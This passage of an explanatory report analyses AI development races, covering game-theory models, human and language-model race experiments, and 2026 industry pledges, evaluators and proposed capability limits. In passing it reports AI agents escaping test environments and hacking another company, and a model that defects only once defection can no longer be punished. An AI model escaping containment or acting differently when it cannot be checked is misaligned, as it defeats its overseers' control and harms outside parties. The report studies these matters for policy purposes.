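Stopping for good is a much bigger step than slowing down, so this problem is probably milder for companies that can resume at will. *Racing to Ruin* also shows that the outcome depends on how much each company trusts its rival's good sense. If each company thinks the other is too likely never to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

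### Where the assumptions push the result

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two companies, while several now compete at the frontier. In Gan's model of the race, two companies put 11 percent of their computing power into making their models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three companies, the share rises to 50 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 75 percent. With four, the share is 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent. Each extra company strengthens both incentives to race, the prize and the shared danger.

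More companies could also have the opposite effect on Fudenberg and Koh's lower cutoff. If every additional rival cut a company's profits as much as the first one did, a joint race would bring each company less growth, and they would prefer joint pacing at lower levels of risk. But one company could still end the pacing for everyone by racing, so each would need confidence that all the others would pace. On balance, extra companies probably make pacing harder to reach, even where they make it more desirable.

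Real companies can also influence safety progress, which the model takes as given. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. If companies that pace together also spend more on safety, the threshold rises faster and pacing becomes more valuable. A racing company that takes computing power from safety work makes its race more dangerous, which also favours pacing.

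Other effects favour racing. If a company's safety research is available to everyone, it also helps competitors, so each company may leave the work to the others. If more capable models speed up safety research, racing raises the threshold too, and slowing down brings less protection. Companies may also respond to better safety by going faster. In Gan's race, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent.

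In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies know exactly where the threshold is and how the hazard rises above it, but real companies know neither. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a proposed limit on the monthly chance of catastrophe and calculates that, without protection, the most advanced model's hazard would be about 57 times the limit. Safety research would have to halve that hazard almost six times. Because nobody knows how productive the research will be, companies that promise to stay under such a limit cannot say how long they will have to wait.

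Uncertainty makes racing more attractive even if both companies share it. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is equally likely to be 0 or 1.8, instead of 0.9 for certain. A joint race is worth 0.5 if the hazard is 0 and 0.263 if it is 1.8. The average is 0.382, compared with 0.345 with a certain hazard of 0.9. The average hazard is the same, but the companies collect profits for much longer if the hazard is 0. Pacing is still slightly better at 0.4, but it has lost most of its advantage. If one company believes that the effective hazard is only 0.4, it values a race at 0.417 and will not pace, however worried the other company is.

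Small private differences in how companies judge the risk could also matter, because in Van Damme and Carlsson's games such differences leave only the risk-dominant equilibrium. Nobody has shown that this happens in Fudenberg and Koh's much more complicated model.

The model's clearest bias against pacing is its assumption that a disaster costs the companies only their own future profits. Many potential harms from AI fall on other people, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a company's incentives can differ from what would be best for society. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that companies would find it easier to pace if they took these harms to others into account.

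In some cases, companies would have to bear only a fairly small share of the outside harm for a joint race to be worth less than pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.417 and pacing 0.4, so the companies race. If each also had to bear a fixed loss of more than about 0.14 in a disaster, that ranking would reverse. That loss is about a third of the value of a company that paces, and far less than the harm a global catastrophe would do to everyone else. As with legal liability, it is difficult to make a company expect to bear any of that harm.

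People who run AI companies may also want things other than profit. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, writes that the heads of leading companies sincerely believe it would be best for the world if their own company won. Concern for the world should make them more careful about disaster. But if each also distrusts the others with powerful AI, they will see a rival's progress as harmful beyond the profits they lose, and will find it harder to accept losing a lead.

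Finally, no company can permanently win the race in this model. A company that gets ahead earns more, but its rival stays in business and can always respond. If the first company to reach some level of capability could shut out its rivals for good, the threat to resume racing would be a weaker deterrent near that point, as it is in a repeated race to AGI. Pacing would then be harder to sustain than the two cutoffs imply, especially if the leader could hide how close it was.

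## Experiments in which people and language models play AI races

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model know every payoff and always choose a best response. Real decision-makers may misjudge the odds, copy a rival or take risks when they fall behind. Researchers can use laboratory races to measure how often people do these things. The most direct experiment so far includes two versions of a stag hunt.

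### A race for a prize of £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to act as a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points that round. Players got 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

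The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, so the average race should last nine rounds. The player who had taken more steps won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

At the end of the race, a winner could lose everything, including the round earnings. The probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. It was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe, and half that for a player who chose it half the time. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none and kept their round earnings. After each round, the players saw each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk.

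Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 players and 2,888 decisions.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's willingness to gamble, measured by a choice among six lotteries, to predict their choices in the race. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. In the 10 percent group, which the experimenters added later, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference was small but statistically significant.

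### Two of the three races are stag hunts

Suppose each player must choose either Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. Two Safe players each expect 50 points from the shared prize and 9 from the rounds, or 59 in total. Let m be the maximum risk. Two Unsafe players each expect 68(1 − m). If one player chooses Unsafe and the other Safe, the Unsafe player wins the whole prize and expects 121.6(1 − m), while the Safe player gets 5.4.

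Both players choosing Safe is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − m), which requires m to be at least about 0.515. Both choosing Unsafe is an equilibrium if 68(1 − m) is at least 5.4, which requires m to be at most about 0.921. Between these values of m, the race is a stag hunt.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe (R) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
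| This player alone always Unsafe (T) | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both always Unsafe (P) | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| The other player alone always Unsafe (S) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Confidence needed to play Safe | Never enough | 68% | 3% |
| Unsafe choices in the experiment | 64% | 56% | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, a player does better by choosing Unsafe, whatever the other player does. Two players who both choose Unsafe also do slightly better than two who both choose Safe, so these players had no coordination problem.

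The other two races have the same two equilibria, but playing Safe takes much more trust in one than in the other. A player should be 68 percent confident that the other will play Safe before doing the same when the maximum risk is 60 percent, but only 3 percent confident when it is 90 percent. If people had weighed these payoffs, Safe should have been far more common in the more dangerous race. Instead, people behaved similarly in both, and the sample was large enough that a gap of more than about ten percentage points would probably have shown up. This is evidence that players did not choose the risk-dominant action.

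An average of 56 percent is far from both all-Safe and all-Unsafe play, so it does not show that the players settled in the same equilibrium. Some pairs may have settled on Safe and others on Unsafe, or most players may have kept switching. Winners who often chose Unsafe tended to have opponents who also did, and this link was stronger when the maximum risk was higher. We would expect this link if pairs settled in different equilibria, but also if players copied each other.

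Real players could change their choice every round, so Fernández Domingos and Han also considered two strategies that copy the rival's previous choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these available, always choosing Safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, copy from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that rival takes only a 10 percent risk and expects about 99 points instead of 59.

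Among these four strategies, only those that open with Unsafe are equilibria when the maximum risk is 60 percent. When it is 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to open with Safe and then copy. A copier whose rival always plays Unsafe stays half a step behind, so the copier loses the race but never faces the danger. By this analysis, neither race is a stag hunt, and play should differ between them even more than risk dominance implies.

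The longer list of strategies is still incomplete. For example, a player facing a copier who opens with Safe could choose Unsafe only in the fifth round, which is the first round after which the game might end. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, this strategy earns about 61 points on average, slightly more than the 59 from always choosing Safe. It would be hard to work all this out during a 20-minute session, and many participants probably relied on simpler rules.

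### What the players reacted to

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to follow their rivals. In their fullest regression, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then do so about 65 percent of the time.

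Part of this pattern may come from differences between pairs, since some pairs may have contained two bold players. In another regression, which allowed each pair its own general tendency to choose Unsafe, the coefficient fell to 0.282 (p = 0.057). But copying also makes the members of a pair alike, so this regression could understate the real effect. An experiment in which a computer chose the rival's moves at random could separate copying from differences between pairs.

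People who opened with Unsafe also chose it somewhat more often later. The coefficient was 0.291 (p < 0.05) in a simple regression and 0.217 (p < 0.1) in the fullest one. The second figure means their odds of choosing Unsafe later were about 1.2 times as high.

The paper's title refers to players who fall behind, but the evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe more often is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead had a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), so players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often than those who were behind. Without first-round choices in the regression, this effect was no longer statistically significant. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the coefficients add up to about +0.17, so a lead went with slightly more Unsafe play. This may be because players who often choose Unsafe tend to be ahead.

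The experiment also cannot show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition, because every participant had a rival and Unsafe paid more in every round. A comparison group in which each participant developed the technology without a rival would help to measure this.

### Language models in the same race

Language models can play the same game thousands of times at little cost. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven models play the race against copies of themselves. The share of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average of 56 percent, and three Google Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

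The models also reacted differently to the danger. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for people and for the five models that have a full breakdown.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
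| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most to the level of risk, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest level and almost never at the highest. The Gemini models also responded more than people did, while the two small OpenAI models hardly responded.

Populations with similar averages can also behave differently. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each population's next choice and measured how much the program relied on each piece of information. The rival's last choice carried 48 percent of the weight for people, 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, the model whose average was closest to the human one. For GPT-5-nano, the most useful information was the gap between the players.

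People's play varied far more than any single model's. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, they found all eleven among the human players, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Varied choices made large groups fail to coordinate in the minimum-effort experiments, whereas copies of one model are more likely to succeed or fail together. Real competitors, however, would probably use different models or give them different instructions.

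Two of the models also played races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew, as Gan's model of the AI race would suggest. Pham and colleagues warn against attributing these figures to group size alone, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies.

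In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when its instructions described a bold executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent), probably because choosing Unsafe had put it in the lead. The human evidence on falling behind is also hard to interpret because players' earlier choices affect their positions.

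Instructions had a much larger effect than position. Changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These results may therefore reflect the instructions more than any lasting attitude to risk.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested understanding only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the players' new positions after a move only 22 percent of the time and an expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. When the researchers gave it the arithmetic for each round, it chose Unsafe 61 percent of the time, up from 52 percent. Larger models probably understand the game better, but the seven models in the main comparison did not take the same test.

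### Advice in one-off dilemmas

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on a wider range of games in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a database of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each built around one of six games. In one story, the head of machine learning at a fictional company must decide whether to delay a product to finish safety work or rush it out before a competitor. Each of 15 models advised both sides of every story separately and scored a success if its two pieces of advice led to the best joint outcome.

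| Game | Number of stories | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict (one action is best for both) | 28 | 100% |
| Pure coordination (the players only need to match) | 180 | 80% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Battle of the sexes (matching is best, but each prefers a different match) | 141 | 47% |

On average, the models cooperated more in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, as theory predicts, but the difference was smaller than one might expect. When a model plays a stag hunt with a copy of itself, neither loses anything if both copies cooperate, yet 43 percent of these cases ended worse than they could have.

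Individual models followed no common pattern. Gemini 3 Flash reached the best outcome in 85 percent of stag hunts and 18 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, while GPT-5.2 did so in 31 and 59 percent. Five of the 15 models did better in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. Perhaps those five cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma because they treated it as a moral question, and treated the stag hunt as a question of prudence. Presentation also mattered. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, the models chose defection, the equilibrium action, about 91 percent of the time.

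Cobben and colleagues also tried adding messages, contracts, penalties, side payments or a mediator to the stories. The mediator helped most, raising the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. But it recommended the cooperative action to each side, so some models may have just followed its recommendation. In chicken, a message that the other side would give way made outcomes worse, raising the share of stories in which neither side gave way from 6 to 26 percent.

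These results cannot show which game AI developers are in, because each story already specifies the game. The story about rushing a product describes rushing while the competitor waits as "clearly the best case", which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. On average, each database entry involving several actors fitted three different games, depending on the payoffs the writer supplied.

Results for one model may not hold for the next. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Rates of cooperation in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. Over successive versions, the rate fell from 50 to 1.5 percent among OpenAI's smaller models and rose from 8 to 57 percent among Google's Flash models.

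Affonso also found that whether a model cooperates can depend on how much of the game is left. In games that everyone knew would last ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. A trial that stopped before the tenth round would have made it look trustworthy. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, when nobody could punish it for defecting.

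### How far the results apply to companies

In the human experiment, a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas most worries about AI races concern disasters that would hurt everyone. Suppose instead that either player's setback wiped out both players' earnings. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe would each expect 10.9 points instead of 27.2, and a lone Safe player would expect 2.2. The confidence a player needs that the other will play Safe, before doing so too, would fall from 68 to 46 percent. Staying half a step behind would also no longer protect a player from the danger.

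Players in the experiment may also have been more careful than companies would be, because each player's setbacks hurt only that player, whereas a disaster caused by an AI company could mostly harm outsiders. It is therefore hard to say whether the experiment makes racing look more or less attractive than it really is.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a game in which language models contribute toward a shared target and all risk a loss if the group misses it. At moderate and high risk, groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the best possible outcome, although the same model took more risks than people did in the race. In mixed groups, the model that contributed least earned the most. Selecting models by their performance relative to their group led groups to miss the target more often than selecting models at random. If investors judge AI companies mainly against their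 competitors, they could similarly reward the least careful company.

The stakes were also tiny. Two players who always chose Safe would earn about £1.18 each from the race, and two who always chose Unsafe with a maximum risk of 90 percent would earn about 14 pence each on average. A company has far more to lose, months to decide, and staff to work out the odds, so it would probably respond more to a change in risk from 60 to 90 percent. The tendency to follow a rival seems more likely to carry over, since people also do this in many repeated prisoner's dilemmas. This tendency would let one company's lapse spread, but it could also help sustain restraint once both sides had begun to show it. Companies would find it harder to follow each other accurately, because they cannot see a rival's safety work as clearly as the players saw each other's choices.

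Finally, the players could not talk, and promises might have led more of them to choose Safe. But when the maximum risk is 60 percent, even a player who plans to race gains if the rival chooses Safe, and so has a reason to promise Safe too. Under the same condition, promises worked in the Barcelona experiment and mostly failed in the Manchester one. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring or a coordinated slowdown to future versions of the race, which would test whether players can make their promises believable.

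## Conditional promises to slow AI development, and ways to check them

Unlike the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, the heads of AI companies can talk to each other, and in 2026 several said publicly that AI development should slow down. If their companies are in a stag hunt, such statements could start a move to joint pacing. For that to happen, each company must believe the others, be able to promise a slowdown without risking slowing down alone, and be able to check that its rivals keep their promises. By December 2026 the companies had said many times that they were willing to slow down, but they had not agreed on what would trigger a slowdown and had only begun to let outsiders check their work.

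### What the public statements revealed

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later.

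The signatories also acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while a company that slows alone risks defeat. But both are also true in a stag hunt. The two games differ in whether a company would gain by racing while all the others held back, and the signatories' remark does not show whether it would.

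Stronger statements came on Saturday 12 September. At 10 a.m. Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the replies. Within about an hour Elon Musk, head of the developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, agreed at 12:30, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

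Because all of this happened in public, it became common knowledge that leaders of four rival developers had endorsed a slower pace, including Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls, but not that they would slow down. Aumann's objection to promises in a stag hunt applies here, since a company that meant to race would also gain if its rivals held back. The companies had another motive as well. Members of Congress were demanding action, and Berkowitz points out that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that they only wanted regulations that suited them, or that the whole thing was an election-season stunt.

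An endorsement of pacing should raise a rival's confidence less the more likely an insincere company is to make it. Suppose a company thinks a rival is 50 percent likely to be willing to pace. If nine in ten willing companies would endorse pacing, but so would seven in ten unwilling ones, an endorsement raises the estimate only to 56 percent. If the rival instead makes a sacrifice that six in ten willing companies would make, but only one in twenty unwilling ones, the estimate rises to 92 percent. With a p* of two-thirds, as in the running matrix, the sacrifice would justify slowing down but the endorsement would not. If four companies all had to slow down for the slowdown to work, each would need to be about 87 percent confident in each of the others, and the sacrifice would still be enough.

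OpenAI took some steps that seem to go against its commercial interests. Altman said that weekend that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But a company that has just lost control of an agent has good reason to stop testing whatever it thinks about pacing, so the pause is weaker evidence of OpenAI's willingness to slow development than it first appears. The commentator Dave Karpf noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale (Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

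### Promises that depend on other companies

OpenAI made an early conditional promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter's example of a trigger was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, such a promise would let the leader be safer, because it would no longer have to cut safety to stay ahead of the runner-up. But the charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values. If, as Cowen writes, the heads of AI companies sincerely believe the world would be best off with their own company winning, they will seldom judge that a rival qualifies.

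On 4 June 2026, Anthropic proposed a different condition: it was, in effect, open to slowing down if others verifiably did so too. Its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development so that safety research and society could keep up. They wanted a system that would let the leading developers verify that rivals around the world had slowed down (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). Without one, they warned, the least cautious developers could catch up. Anthropic planned to spend the following months asking governments, researchers and rival companies whether a coordinated slowdown could work in practice (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

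A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, and that no single company should decide the pace. A law would bind every company under it at once, much as Sweden's switch to driving on the right bound every driver. Until a government acts, however, this position commits OpenAI to nothing. Altman went further in September, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before it addressed safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

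An assurance contract, which binds each signer only if enough others sign, is a useful standard for comparing these promises.

| | Who must join | What triggers it | What it binds the company to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance contract | A stated number of signers | Enough signatures | A stated action |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | One rival close to AGI | OpenAI's judgment of that rival | Stop competing and help |
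| Anthropic, June 2026 | Leading developers worldwide | A verified slowdown by rivals | Nothing specific yet |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Every company under the law | A government's decision | Whatever the law requires |

If every company promises to slow down once the others have done so, nobody goes first. An assurance contract avoids this because it takes effect once the required companies have signed, rather than once they have slowed down. Four companies could each sign a pledge to develop no faster than a stated rate from 1 March if all four had signed by 1 February. A company that signed would lose nothing if another refused. None of the promises in the table included a list of required signers, a date and a speed.

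### Whether one company can pull the others along

Amodei thinks one company can change its rivals' behavior without a contract, through what he calls a race to the top (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026). He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic has published.

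The July signatories, by contrast, thought that no company could slow down alone. Both views can be right, because they concern different practices. A company that publishes its safety tests loses a little time and may gain better recruits, so it can come out ahead even if no rival follows. Its rivals then have a reason to copy it. A company that develops at half speed loses far more time, and a few good recruits will hardly make up for that.

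Such rewards could still make a slowdown easier to start. If admiring recruits and customers raise the payoff from slowing down alone, p* falls, and the company needs less confidence in its rivals before it slows down. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down somewhat when one company does, which suggests that slowing down alone has some effect.

Amodei admits that his strategy involves a tension, because a leading company has more influence on the others, but being ahead also accelerates the whole field. A company that follows this strategy therefore has a reason to race to keep its influence. His evidence that the influence is strong comes mostly from his own experience of recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

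Outside evaluators are a better test because the whole industry could see what happened. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to using them without waiting for other companies. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, and 17 days later six companies signed a document that called for outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's example may have influenced them, but they might have agreed to something similar anyway after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

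### Evaluators inside the companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. Companies first let outside evaluators in, then companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and speed, and finally governments seek a global agreement. The evaluators would come from organisations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them.

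They would also need something to measure. In September Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three quantities: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures and said it would expect them to change if companies coordinated on pace. A secret race would probably show up first in how a company divides its computing power, because training a larger model takes a lot of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can depend on how soon a company learns of its rival's hidden progress, and on-site evaluators would help it learn sooner.

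METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates how this works in practice. METR had unusually deep access, and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment. METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

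The evidence that would best convince a rival may therefore be too sensitive for a company to share. An evaluator that the rivals trust can examine the evidence and report only a verdict, but that verdict may still be unclear. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

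The more companies there are, the more reliable the evaluators have to be. Suppose each company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that any given rival will race in secret, evaluators never accuse an honest company, and p* is again two-thirds. With two companies, evaluators need to catch only half of all secret racers, since a clean report then leaves each company two-thirds confident that the other is not racing. With four companies that must all slow down together, evaluators have to catch about 86 percent.

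Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's own staff. Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He would be right in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt reliable information may be enough for companies to cooperate, so companies that don't know which game they are in have reason to want penalties as well. A company that invites evaluators can also send them away, although its rivals would presumably notice.

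### The White House Accord and Anthropic's further steps

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should have.

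1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal and outside auditors.

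The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards. The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements, though it leaves open making the measures law. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself.

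None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI. The outside auditor reports to the company's own board. This may well make the company safer, but rivals never see the reports, so the audits do little to help them decide whether to slow down. The regular meetings could matter more, because they bring together most of the companies that would have to agree on a pace.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. They would face speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and the industry as a whole would pace frontier development. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily, and hoped to formalise these steps over time. He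 still considered halting AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

Anthropic took these steps without waiting for its rivals, which avoids the question of who goes first. But because the steps are unilateral, they depend only on Anthropic's own resolve, and a rival that wants to rely on them has to guess how long they will last if Anthropic starts to fall behind.

### What a limit would measure

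Companies that want to slow down together also have to agree on what to limit, and that choice can favour one company over another. A common limit on speed preserves the leader's advantage, whereas a common limit on capability makes the leader wait while the others catch up. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

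Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a measure based on perplexity on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how unsure the model is about text it has not seen before. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss.

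Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that perplexity could therefore serve as a shared measure of general intelligence. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross these limits until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. He expected further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.70 to 0.68.

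He also published OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on part of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR calculated that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about 11 months at the old rate but less than seven weeks at the new one, which would leave rival companies little time to negotiate.

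On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. But as Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman did not propose a value for it, name anyone to check compliance, or say what should happen to a company that broke the rules. Their proposal had a clearer trigger than the promises of June, but it was not yet complete enough for a company to sign.

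Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same comparison for two of the models.

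| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

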